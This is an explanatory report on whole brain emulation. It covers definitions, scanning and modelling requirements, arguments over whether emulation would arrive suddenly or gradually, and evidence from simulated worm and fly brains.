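# Will whole brain emulation arrive suddenly or gradually, and how do forecasters justify their probabilities?

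## What is whole brain emulation, and what would make its arrival sudden or gradual?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular brain into a computer model that works as that brain does. Popular writing often calls it mind uploading. In the version that most researchers expect, machines would record the structure of a preserved brain in fine detail, software would turn the record into a model, and a computer would run it with a simulated body for it to sense and move. A successful copy of a person's brain would have that person's memories and skills, and the copy's owner could run as many copies as the available computers allowed.

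By the stricter definitions, nobody has yet built such a copy, even of a worm's nervous system. Forecasters disagree about both when and how emulation will arrive. Some expect decades of useless prototypes and then an emulation that works all at once, while others expect a long run of partial successes. The disagreement about how is partly about words, because writers use both "emulation" and "sudden" in several ways.

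### Emulation, simulation and imitation

The term "emulation" comes from computing. In the Scientific American interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, the economist Robin Hanson described two ways to move an old program to a new computer. A programmer can watch the old program, guess how it works and write a new one that does the same. Or the programmer can write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the old program unchanged without learning how it works. Brain emulation applies the second method to neurons. Hanson calls each emulated brain an "em", and his book *The Age of Em* imagines an economy full of them.

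Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that later work still builds on, draw the line this way: a simulation mimics a system's outward results, and an emulation mimics the internal causes of those results. They also give a formal version. Describe a brain by its state x, which changes from moment to moment by a rule f that takes in the current inputs I, and which produces outputs O:

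x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A computer model simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if it also changes state by the same rule as the brain, apart from a relabelling of the states. Applied strictly, this standard is too demanding, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences at the start grow until the copy and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, on which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's random noise. An emulation of someone need not make the same choice at the same moment, but it has to stay within the range of what that person might have done.

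An emulation has to reproduce the brain's inner workings because a system can match a person's recorded behaviour without working the same way inside. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely output a plausible invention. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, and many different systems could produce the same pages.

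People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Maximilian Schons, who led the work on that report, wrote in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that large language models are not brain simulators, since they resemble brains about as much as a jet resembles a bird. He later told the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation in Seattle, that "in a sense" they are. In either case, they are not emulations. Simulating as many neurons as a human brain contains does not make a model an emulation either. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics processors, but they guessed the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, so the model did not copy any person's actual connections. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a model of a fruit fly's brain moving a virtual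 body and called the result a whole-brain emulation, according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" once it includes 90% of the neurons, but to judge whether it is an emulation they also consider other criteria, including the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types and the capacity of connections to change with experience.

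### Scanning, modelling and computing

Whole brain emulation requires three technologies to become good enough. One is scanning, which records the structure of the brain. With today's methods, technicians preserve the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. The process destroys the brain, so if a scan misses something important, it cannot be repeated on the same person.

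Modelling turns the scan into a running simulation. A connectome shows that one neuron touches another, but not how strongly the first affects the second, how each cell responds to its inputs, or how all of this changes as the brain learns. A 2026 analysis, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, likens the scan to the weights of an artificial neural network and the missing knowledge to the rules for using and updating them. An emulation needs both, and researchers learn the rules mostly by recording and stimulating living brains. Zanichelli and colleagues treat this work as a separate capability, but this report includes it under modelling because its main uses here are to set a model's parameters and check its predictions.

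Computing supplies the memory, the processing speed and the bandwidth between processors to run the model at a useful pace.

Sandberg and Bostrom deliberately leave a theory of how the mind works off this list. They hypothesize that a complete inventory of the brain's parts, together with the local rules for how the parts affect one another, would be enough for thought to emerge in the model as it does in the brain, even if nobody understood how. They concede that builders would still need some higher-level understanding, if only to know which data to collect and whether the model was working.

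### Levels of detail and levels of success

How detailed an emulation must be depends on what physicists call scale separation, which means that a system's large-scale behavior can be predicted without tracking smaller-scale events. An engineer can predict a laser's beam from a few large-scale quantities because the behavior of its many atoms averages out, but this doesn't work for turbulent water. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has scale separation at some level, and say that emulation is infeasible if it doesn't.

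Their roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from abstract modules of thought (level 1) down to quantum interactions (level 11). For six of these levels, the table shows the processing power needed to emulate a human brain and the earliest year a million dollars would buy it if 2008 trends continued.

| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Year, supercomputer trend | Year, ordinary computer trend |
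|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | Single neurons firing, with changing synapses | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels within each cell | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of metabolites and transmitters | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene expression | 10²⁶ | 2048 | 2093 |
| 10 | Positions of single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

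The level 5 estimate of 10²² operations a second comes from multiplying 10¹⁵ small compartments in the brain's cells by 10³ operations per update and 10⁴ updates a second. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop that led to the roadmap, most of the experts thought levels 4 to 6 would be enough, though two suspected that early emulations might need level 8 or 9. Moving from level 4 to level 6 multiplies the required computation by ten million and delays the date when the hardware is available by 25 years on one trend and 45 on the other.

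Success also comes in levels. Levels 1 and 2 are preparations: a list of the brain's parts, a complete scan and a database joining the two. At level 3 the model produces activity of the kind that brains produce, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. At level 4 it shows the full range of behaviour and learning typical of its species. At level 5 it resembles one particular brain more than any other and keeps most of that brain's memories and skills. Level 6a is a social test, in which the emulation can hold down a human job and, at the limit, people who knew the original cannot tell the two apart. Levels 6b and 6c concern whether the emulation is conscious and whether it is the same person. These are questions for philosophers such as Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, and forecasts of the technology can mostly leave them out. The other levels matter to forecasts because two forecasters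 who expect the same progress may give dates decades apart if one counts the first model of a sleeping brain as "emulation" and the other counts only a model that can do a human job.

### Five meanings of "sudden"

People easily confuse the different meanings of "sudden", as a public debate shows. In *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued about whether one AI project could outpace the rest of the world. Hanson offered emulation as a case where it might. He argued that an emulation is worthless until it works, but then it works as well as a person and its makers can run many copies. Yudkowsky restated this as an economic shock caused by a curve with a step in it, then imagined a laboratory that got there with "one little extra year" of work. Within a page, the two had discussed four things that can each be sudden without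 the others: the shape of a curve, the price of computing, the state of the economy and the size of one laboratory's lead.

The curve's horizontal axis is the quality of the technology, and its vertical axis is how well the emulation functions. A steep rise means there is a threshold, a narrow range of quality within which the emulation goes from useless to working. Neither axis shows time, so how long the crossing takes depends on how fast the technology improves. If the threshold runs from 97% to 99% on some measure of accuracy, a field that gains two points a year crosses it in one year, while a field that gains a fifth of a point a year takes ten. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, also separates speed from continuity for AI in general, where progress can be fast and smooth or slow and full of jumps.

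*Transition time* is the number of years between a first partial success and a working human emulation. It depends heavily on which partial success is counted as the first. The roadmap's milestones run from a worm through an insect or a snail to a mouse, a larger mammal and a human. In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported estimates of three to eight years for emulations of a larval zebrafish and a fruit fly, and a few decades for a human. That transition is slow if counted from the fly emulation, but might look very quick if counted from the first time a human brain is scanned under a microscope.

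Emulations would have to be cheap as well as functional to affect the economy quickly. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, assumes they begin to compete with people at roughly a million dollars each. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the running cost at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. At the lower figure, a working year of 2,000 hours costs $40 million, and few employers would pay that for an emulation of an ordinary worker.

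Another factor is one project's lead over its rivals. A one-year lead could be decisive if the winner could run thousands of fast copies in that time, but would mean little if it could afford only one slow copy. A steep threshold does not by itself create a lead, since several laboratories using the same published methods may cross it in the same month.

The remaining sense concerns public warning, which depends on what outsiders see and believe. Secrecy can prevent that warning, and so can a loss of interest in the field. Sandberg points out that a breakthrough in neuroscience might come after society had dismissed the field for its lack of progress.

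An invented history shows how these can differ. In 2040 a laboratory emulates a fly, and in 2052 another emulates a mouse. For the next eleven years every attempt at a human brain produces only noise and seizures, and funders and newspapers lose interest. Then, in the spring of 2063, researchers correct the model of one family of receptors, and within weeks an emulated human brain can hold a conversation. Two rival groups repeat the result by autumn. An hour of emulated thought costs $64,000 at first, and the price halves every two years, reaching about $60 in 2083. In this history, function rose steeply and the public had almost no warning. Yet 23 years separated the fly from the human, no project held a significant lead, and the economy had two decades to adjust. Whether emulation arrived "suddenly" in 2063 therefore depends on which of these measures is meant.

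Chalmers and other philosophers use "gradual uploading" to mean replacing one person's neurons a few at a time. "Gradual" here describes the procedure, which could itself become available suddenly.

### Why a wide range of dates says nothing about speed

Forecasts of whole brain emulation are usually probabilities, which here mean degrees of belief. A forecaster who gives an event a 30% probability considers 30 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. Nobody can repeat the invention of emulation to measure how often it happens, so the only outside check is the forecaster's record on other questions. About 30% of the events they gave a 30% probability should have happened.

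Forecasters predict a date by spreading probability over many years and reporting a few points of the distribution. Sandberg's model gives emulation a 25% chance of arriving by 2053, 50% by 2064 and 75% by 2080. The median is 2064, so arrival is as likely before that year as after it. Half of the probability lies in the 27 years between the 25th percentile, 2053, and the 75th, 2080. All three forecasts are conditional on emulation arriving eventually. For a reader who thinks there is only a 60% chance of that, the probability of emulation is 30% by 2064 (0.6 × 50%) and 45% by 2080 (0.6 × 75%), and it passes 50% only after 2080.

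Sandberg concludes that the probability of emulation can go from negligible to geopolitically relevant within a few decades. This describes how belief accumulates over possible arrival dates, not how long emulation will take to arrive, so it would hold equally if the event itself took an afternoon.

Two hypothetical forecasters can give nearly identical average forecasts while disagreeing about how sudden the transition will be. Ana is certain that the change from useless prototypes to working human emulations will take one year, but she has no idea which year, so she spreads the starting date evenly from 2030 to 2130. Ben is certain that progress will be steady, from nothing in 2030 to a complete emulation in 2130. Ben therefore expects the technology to be 50% of the way there at the start of 2080. For the same date, Ana gives a 49% chance that the change is over, a 1% chance that it is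 under way and a 50% chance that it has not begun, which averages to 49.5%. Their average forecasts never differ by more than half a percentage point during the century, even though Ana expects the transition to take one year and Ben expects it to take 100. To tell their views apart, someone has to ask how much time they expect between one named milestone and another.

Real forecasts show the same pattern. Schons's optimistic estimate for the first human emulation is the late 2040s, with error bars of a further 20 to 50 years. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* quotes that estimate and broadly accepts it. It also estimates how long the physical steps would take if a superintelligent AI handled everything else: 3 to 12 months for experiments on neurons, 2 to 4 months for tests on mice, and 2 to 4 months to scan a human brain, for a total of 7 to 20 months if done in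 sequence. The comparison is loose because only the second estimate assumes help from AI, but the two estimates are consistent.

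## Must an emulation be nearly complete before it does anything useful?

The main argument for a sudden arrival is that an emulation is worthless until it works. Hanson made this argument at the Jane Street debate while answering a question from the audience, and admitted that emulation fitted Yudkowsky's worries better than his own expectations. He had spent much of the evening arguing that machines would get smarter through many small innovations, which rival projects would pick up from one another, so nobody working alone in a basement could outpace the rest of the world.

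### The alien signal and the wrong number

Hanson compared an unfinished emulation to an alien signal that nobody can decode. Listeners hear only noise until someone works out the code, and then they receive the aliens' technical secrets at full speed. Yudkowsky asked whether Hanson gave such a threshold a probability above 50%. Hanson replied that it depended on which technology was ready last. His answer concerned how many copies people could afford to run, and he never gave a probability for the threshold itself.

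Yudkowsky said that dialling 90% of his phone number correctly "does not get you 90% of Eliezer Yudkowsky". By then he was talking about chimpanzees, whose brains are much like ours but who do no science. Hanson agreed with him about emulation but doubted that the comparison fitted chimpanzees, because he thought humans had pulled ahead more through social cooperation than through a better brain design.

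Neither comparison shows that brains work this way. Phone companies assign numbers arbitrarily, so dialling one wrong digit reaches a stranger. But a face in a photograph is still recognisable after a tenth of the pixels are replaced with random colours. Hanson's argument holds only if thinking depends on the parts of a brain as a phone call depends on the digits dialled, so that even a small error makes it fail.

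Hanson's earlier essay *Emulations Go Foom* (2008) describes how this threshold would affect investors. A project would first buy as much fidelity as it could afford, until someone could hold a conversation with the result. Few investors tolerate ten years of losses, so he expected most projects to fail within a decade and teach only what not to try. Once one emulation worked, its makers would start simplifying it, checking each time that it stayed sane, and he expected them to cut the cost by several orders of magnitude fairly easily.

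If they could remove that much, most of the detail in the first working emulation was never necessary. Sandberg and Bostrom, in their roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute, also suggest that early emulations may need finer detail than later ones, because the builders will not yet know which details matter. That ignorance would account for part of the threshold. A brain model might still work if greatly simplified, but nobody could find out how much to simplify it until they had a working one.

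### Copying a finished technology

In *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of a book by Nick Bostrom, Katja Grace (2014) wrote that technology almost always improves fairly smoothly, but that emulation might not, because its makers would be stealing a technology instead of designing one. She compared this to an advanced civilisation leaving its nanotechnology in a locked box. People could improve their lock picks for decades without gaining any nanotechnology, then get all of it when the lock opened. Forecasters call such a jump a discontinuity, meaning performance far above what the past trend predicted. Grace thought that people who use the word about AI usually mean something like a hundredfold improvement over a short period.

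Engineers usually make gradual progress by building a machine that almost does the job and finding out why it almost succeeds. Someone copying a brain can skip that stage. Hanson told Scientific American that, under his plan, the makers of an emulation need only a model of how each type of brain cell processes signals.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Grace that her comparison was apt but left out the continuum between learning useful principles from the brain and copying it in every detail. Before anyone had a cheap human emulation, growing knowledge of the brain could reduce the computing power an emulation needs, help reproduce particular features of human thinking, supply ideas for other kinds of AI, or lead to superhuman performance in some fields. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* goes further and argues that nobody can reach a full emulation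 without first producing partial ones, which AI developers could exploit.

Partial results are clearly useful for research. Sandberg and Bostrom compare a complete database of the brain's parts to the genome databases that changed cell biology, and they expect partial emulations to help with pattern recognition and with devices that connect brains to computers. Schons, writing for Asimov Press, values brain models for the study of disease and consciousness, because researchers can manipulate them freely and the models retain much of the realism of living tissue. None of these uses requires a model that can hold a conversation. Hanson was considering only whether an emulation can replace a worker, and a database of brain parts has no value by that measure.

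Grace answered Christiano by revising her analogy to involve many locked boxes. People would have the whole technology once they combined enough lock-picking with enough understanding of what was inside. She still expected a jump across much of the range between the two, wherever copying well was a large part of the work. She could not think of anything else that people try to copy in this way, which makes the argument hard to check against history.

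Christiano himself guessed that emulation was "particularly likely to result in a big jump in capabilities". This fits his reply because he also thought the continuum made emulation less likely to happen at all. If neuroscience goes well, its insights speed up ordinary AI, which may then arrive first. Emulation is most likely to arrive first if imaging and computing become good while neuroscience stays poor, so that people can copy a brain before they understand how it works.

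Some invented numbers illustrate the size of this effect. Suppose neuroscience has a 70% chance of going well. If it does, emulation has a 10% chance of arriving before AI, and a 20% chance of arriving as a jump if it comes first. If neuroscience goes badly, those chances are 50% and 80%. Emulation then comes first 22% of the time (0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50%), and 61% of those arrivals are jumps. Averaging the two chances of a jump, weighted 70 to 30, without accounting for how likely emulation is to come first in each case would give 38%.

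Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology*, a short note on the debate, raises the question of whether Christiano would apply to emulation his general rule that somebody makes a bad version of a thing before anyone makes a good one. He came close to answering this in his 2014 comment, where he said he thought the rule was weaker for emulation than elsewhere.

Hanson, Grace and Christiano usually expect gradual progress, but all three make an exception for emulation. Their agreement deserves some weight because none of them had a theory of sudden change to defend. However, they were reasoning from much the same analogy in informal conversation, and none had measured how a brain model's behaviour changes with its accuracy. Their agreement is therefore better evidence that the argument is plausible than that the threshold exists.

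### Ten digits and ten thousand parts

In the phone-number comparison, if a caller gets each of ten digits right with probability 0.9, the chance of getting them all right is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. At 80% accuracy per digit the chance is 11%, and at 99% it is 90%. With so few parts, the chance of success rises gradually as accuracy improves. At 90% accuracy, ten attempts with independent errors give a 99% chance that at least one gets through, but redialling doesn't help a caller who wrote the number down wrongly.

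If a larger system has 10,000 parts that must all be right, and each has a 90% chance of being right, the chance of success is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁴⁵⁸. For an even chance of success, each part would need a 99.993% chance of being right.

Few people think a brain is that fragile, so suppose the system works whenever at least 9,000 of its 10,000 parts are right, and that each part is right or wrong independently of the others. At 89% accuracy, the expected number of correct parts is 8,900, and the standard deviation, or typical variation around that number, is √(10,000 × 0.89 × 0.11), about 31 parts. Reaching 9,000 would take a result more than three standard deviations above the average, which happens less than once in a thousand attempts. At 90% accuracy, about half of all attempts succeed. At 91%, the expected number of correct parts is 9,100, and fewer than one attempt in a thousand fails.

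Tolerating errors therefore lowers the accuracy threshold from above 99.99% to 90% but does not remove it. A threshold remains because the more independent parts there are, the closer the share of correct parts stays to the accuracy of each one. With 100 parts and the same 90% rule, the chance of success rises from 10% to 90% as accuracy rises from 85% to 93%. With 10,000 parts, the same rise happens between 89.6% and 90.4%. With billions of independent parts, the range would be too narrow to measure.

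### How long a crossing takes

Converting these accuracy figures into years requires an assumption about progress. The assumption in the table is that builders start with half the parts wrong and halve the error rate every ten years. The last three columns show when 10% of attempts would work, when 90% would, and the time between the two.

| System | Accuracy for 10% success | Accuracy for 90% success | Year of 10% success | Year of 90% success | Years to cross |
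|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 parts, all must be right | 79% | 99% | 13 | 56 | 43 |
| 10,000 parts, all must be right | 99.98% | 99.999% | 111 | 155 | 44 |
| 10,000 independent parts, 90% must be right | 89.6% | 90.4% | 23 | 24 | 1 |
| 10,000 parts in 20 types, 90% must be right | 76% | 94% | 10 | 31 | 21 |

In the second and third rows, the system that tolerates no errors takes 44 years to go from 10% to 90% success, while the one that tolerates a thousand errors takes one year. The strict system's error rate has to fall about 22-fold over that range, or four and a half halvings. The tolerant system's only has to fall from 10.4% to 9.6%, about a ninth of a halving. If brains tolerate scattered errors, then on these assumptions a working emulation comes sooner and, counterintuitively, more abruptly.

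Slower progress would lengthen the time in every row. If builders of the tolerant system gained 0.025 percentage points of accuracy a year near the threshold, they would need about 30 years to cross a range less than one point wide. Newspaper readers would see repeated failures, then occasional successes, then more frequent ones.

Progress might well slow down below a sharp threshold, because builders cannot easily tell whether a change has helped. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* makes a related criticism of the Blue Brain project, an early attempt to simulate brain tissue on a supercomputer. Comparing a simulation's behaviour with a real animal's becomes useful only when the simulation is already close, so until then researchers need another way to check their progress. They can compare simulated cells or small circuits with recordings from living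 tissue. Sandberg and Bostrom wanted such checks at every step, so that bad data would not confuse later steps. With good tests of the components, the field could improve steadily while the whole emulation still produced nothing.

### Errors that come in groups

The answer changes if the errors are correlated, meaning that when one part is wrong, others tend to be wrong too. Errors in an emulation almost certainly would be correlated, because builders who follow Hanson's plan would write one model for each type of cell, and a mistake in that model would affect every cell of that type.

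The last row of the table shows a simple case of this effect, with the 10,000 parts divided into 20 types of 500 each. It assumes that builders get each type entirely right or entirely wrong, so the system works when at least 18 types are right. Attempts succeed 62% of the time at 89% accuracy and 73% of the time at 91%. When the parts were independent, the same increase in accuracy took the system from almost certain failure to almost certain success.

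That curve describes many attempts by different builders, not gradual improvement in one emulation. An emulation with 17 cell types right still fails, and it starts to work when its builders correct one more. Correlated errors make the date of success harder to predict and spread rival laboratories' successes over more years, but each laboratory's emulation can still go from useless to working in an afternoon. Correlation can also help the builders, because one correction repairs every cell of a type.

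Small errors matter more when every part shares them. Suppose a circuit remembers something by passing a signal round a loop, and the signal has to return at exactly its original strength. If every connection is 1% too weak, the signal keeps 99% of its strength on each round and only 67% after 40 rounds. If instead each of 10,000 equally important connections has its own random error of 1%, the errors mostly cancel, leaving a typical net error of 0.01%, and the signal still has more than 99% of its strength after 40 rounds.

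Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, found this kind of fragility in models of the circuit that a fruit fly uses as a compass. They trained networks based on the wiring of four flies to remember a direction. The trained networks were typically off by less than 1°, compared with 90° for guessing. When they strengthened or weakened all the connections by 1%, the error rose to between 10° and 28°. A 2% change raised it to between 21° and 51°.

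Scanning errors can be correlated too, since a program that misses one kind of synapse misses it throughout the brain. To test this, Yad and Nabila moved trained networks onto a second record of the same fly's wiring, made with different synapse-detecting software. The typical error was 83°, little better than guessing. Retuning about thirty numbers, one for each cell type, reduced it only to 61°. When the two records differed only in whether they left out weak connections, the same retuning reduced the error from 45° to 8°.

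Evolution presumably faced the same problem. Living flies keep their sense of direction although no two have identical wiring. In recordings from 15 of them, the compass drifted gradually in the dark and much less in bright light, which suggests that vision keeps correcting it. Yad and Nabila made their networks sturdier by adding random noise during training. At a medium level of noise, the error after a 5% cut in all connections fell from 67° to 25°, but the error with the connections unchanged rose from 0.6° to about 12°. Real brains may also have gained robustness by losing precision. An emulation would benefit only if its builders reproduced whatever makes the brain robust.

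### What brain damage suggests

Brains can keep working despite a great deal of damage. People with Parkinson's disease have usually lost a large share of the dopamine-producing cells in one brain region before anyone notices a tremor. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's cerebrum to stop severe epilepsy, and many of these children later walk, talk and go to school. After a surgeon removed parts of both his temporal lobes in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories, but he kept his speech and intelligence. If errors in an emulation act like injuries, early emulations should behave more like people with brain damage than like programs that produce meaningless output. Even an emulation that thought only as well as someone whose thinking was mildly impaired would be remarkable.

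This kind of damage makes the threshold less sharp because a brain has many abilities and loses them separately. If a brain had 100 abilities, each with its own sharp threshold, and those thresholds were spread evenly between 80% and 99% accuracy, about 53 abilities would work at 90% accuracy and about 79 at 95%. The emulation would improve steadily as accuracy rose, but its value to an employer could stay near zero for years and then rise quickly, because most jobs need several abilities at once. If each job needed five of the hundred, picked at random, the emulation could do about 4% of jobs at 90% accuracy, 30% at 95% and 77% at 98%.

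Simulated flies allow a more direct test, because researchers can damage them at will. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, put a model of a fly's nervous system into a simulated body and gave it three sources of odour to find. The undamaged model found all three every time. When the researchers removed neurons at random, performance fell by degrees:

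| Neurons removed at random | Odour sources found, out of 3 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 |
| 5% | 2.53 |
| 10% | 2.20 |
| 20% | 2.50 |
| 30% | 1.30 |
| 50% | 0.30 |
| 70% | 0.18 |

The decline is gradual, though fairly steep, and most of it comes between 20% and 50%. Removing just the 1% of neurons with the most synapses ended navigation completely, largely because the legs stopped working.

In *From Connection Loss to Collision*, Gao (2026) found even more tolerance of damage in a different fly model, whose task was to escape a pursuer. Gao deleted half of the model's 15 million connections at random. When the fly turned in proportion to the threat's estimated angle, the pursuer reached it in 11 of 48 chases. When the fly used only the threat's direction and always turned at full speed, the pursuer never reached it. Without damage, the fly escaped every time under both rules. Gao warns that the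 two rules gave the undamaged fly different margins of safety, and the gap between the rules was much smaller in two further versions of the model. These results may mean that a crude task hides errors that a precise one would expose.

Both tasks require little of the brain. Gao's chases lasted one second. In the experiment by Minnick and colleagues, a hand-written rule determined the odour's direction, and the network mainly supplied a single number for how attractive the odour was. A fly's ability to walk towards a smell after losing a fifth of its neurons is therefore weak evidence that a human emulation could still write a letter after losing the same proportion.

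Some circuits can fail when they lose a single neuron. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated walking circuit that earlier researchers had pruned to 148 neurons. Removing any one of its three interneurons, the cells that link inputs to outputs, stopped it from producing a proper walking rhythm. Larger circuits of 221 neurons also failed if they lacked one of the three, so the extra cells did not provide a backup. But how sharp a threshold looks depends partly on how strictly researchers define "working". When Mahdavi and colleagues doubled the loss of rhythm they would accept, from 0.05 to 0.10 on their scale, they found other circuits of about the same size that passed.

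A more basic problem with the comparison to injury is that an injury removes some parts of a brain and leaves the rest exactly right, whereas an emulation may contain every part and have all of them slightly wrong. Drugs are a closer comparison. The anaesthetic propofol strengthens the effect of one family of inhibitory receptors throughout the brain, and the patient loses consciousness within about a minute, even though every neuron and connection is still in place. Strychnine weakens the effect of another family and causes convulsions. An emulation with one type of receptor wrong everywhere could produce either result, and would then look like the failures Hanson predicted.

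Not every shared change is so destructive. The chemical reactions behind nerve signals typically run two to three times faster for every ten degrees of warming, so a fever of two degrees speeds them up by roughly 15% to 25%. Most people with such a fever can still talk sensibly. One possible reason is that warmth speeds up excitation and inhibition together, while propofol changes the balance between them. Living brains also adjust the strength of their own connections when activity drifts too high or too low. An emulation without those adjustments would be more fragile than the brain it copied. Including them might let it correct some of its builders' mistakes.

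The fly model built by Minnick and colleagues contains a shared error of this kind. One class of cells in its smell system excites its neighbours far too strongly, so an odour activates 68% of the cells in the fly's main centre for smell memory, compared with 5% to 10% in a real fly. The simulated fly still finds nearly every odour source, but it cannot learn properly. When the researchers applied a punishment signal without any odour, it came to avoid the odour anyway. Reducing the output of that one class of cells to 15% of its original strength corrected this, and the fly then learned to avoid an odour only when the punishment came with it.

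## What do models of worm, fly and mouse brains show so far?

Most of the unfinished animal brain models built so far reproduce some of the animal's behaviour or brain activity. How much they reproduce has depended less on the number of neurons than on what the builders knew about those neurons. These results are evidence against the threshold argument, which holds that a brain model is useless until it is nearly complete. If that were true, the unfinished models should produce only noise.

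Zanichelli and colleagues scored the published models from 0 to 3 on each of ten features and found none that did well on all ten. Two of the five authors, Philip Shiu and Anton Arkhipov, have built fly and mouse models, so their praise for those models deserves a little caution.

### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* is a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. In 1986, after about 15 years of work, John White and colleagues published a map of its nervous system, the first connectome of any animal. Their computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, was not powerful enough, so they traced the cells by hand on printed micrographs. The map contained about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one cell releases a transmitter onto another, and 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly between cells. Other groups have since mapped about ten individual worms.

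Forty years later, no simulated worm has been accepted as an emulation. OpenWorm, a community project begun in 2011, built a simulated worm that crawls. In the version described in 2018, signals ran only from the neurons to the body, so the worm could not react to its surroundings. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues added signals in the other direction with BAAIWorm, which models 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail and connects them to a soft body with 96 muscles. Its behaviour is mostly limited to zigzagging towards an attractive chemical, much as a real worm does.

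The BAAIWorm team checked five of the model's neurons against electrical recordings and gave the rest parameters borrowed from similar cells. They then adjusted the connections until the correlations between the activity of each pair of neurons, which can range from −1 to 1, resembled those in real worms. The mean squared error was 0.076, so the model's correlations were typically off by about 0.28. Because the team tuned the connections to get this match, the result shows that the worm's wiring can produce such activity, but not that the wiring determines it.

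A circuit of two neurons illustrates the problem. Suppose a wiring diagram shows that each neuron has a synapse onto the other, but not whether each synapse excites or inhibits. The same diagram then fits three circuits that behave differently. If both synapses excite, activity in either neuron can keep the pair switched on, and the circuit holds a memory. If both inhibit, the more active neuron silences the other, and the circuit works as a switch. If one excites and the other inhibits, the pair may oscillate.

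Worm neurons also signal to cells they don't touch by releasing neuropeptides, small molecules that drift to any cell with the right receptor. Researchers have identified 461 peptide-receptor pairs. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes the connectome did not predict, because some travelled outside the synapses. No simulation of the worm yet includes neuropeptides.

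In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT, concluded from the worm that "a wiring diagram alone does not contain sufficient information to simulate a brain". Randi's experiment is better evidence for this than the lack of a digital worm, which could have other causes. One possible cause is too little effort. Schons writes in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that OpenWorm lists about 125 contributors after a decade and had to rely on data that other laboratories had collected for their own purposes. Another is that neural activity in worms is hard to record. Schons wrote for Asimov Press that a crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and that the best recordings capture about half of the neurons in a worm held still and under a third in one that moves freely.

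More recordings would improve predictions of worm brain activity, but slowly. Simeon and colleagues (2024) pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained neural networks to predict neural activity without data on how the neurons are connected. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds, or 14 seconds. Each doubling of the data cut the error by a factor of 1.57. If the length of an accurate prediction grows by the same factor, reaching 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take nearly five doublings (1.57⁴·⁹ ≈ 9), or recordings from about 8,400 worms.

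### The fly

Researchers have recorded a far smaller share of the fly's brain than of the worm's, but their models of the fly's brain work better. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Correcting the software's tracing of the neurons took 33 person-years.

The same year, Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a simulation with very little other information. Every neuron follows the same rule. It adds up its inputs, gradually loses what it has accumulated, and fires if the total reaches a fixed level. The strength of each connection is its number of synapses on the map multiplied by one constant for the whole brain. Whether a connection excites or inhibits depends on which transmitter the sending cell probably uses. The constant was the only number they fitted, and they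 set it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second drove a motor neuron for the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, to about 80% of its maximum rate.

They then compared the simulation with real flies, checking for instance which neurons respond to a taste and whether silencing a neuron stops the fly from feeding. Of 164 predictions about feeding and grooming, 91% were correct. Nobody can tune one constant to fit 164 separate results, so most of this success must come from the wiring and the signs of the connections. But how impressive the score is depends on the mix of tests. If 80% of them had shown no effect in real flies, a model that always predicted no effect would have scored 80%.

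The simulated task was also easy, because the model's neurons stay silent until something stimulates them, so no other activity interferes with the response to sugar. Zanichelli and colleagues know of no fly simulation in which every neuron is active at even its resting rate. Shiu's model also leaves out gap junctions, learning and most of the effects of chemicals such as dopamine. Feeding and grooming are only a small part of what a fly does, and one automated analysis of flies' postures distinguished more than 100 behavioural states.

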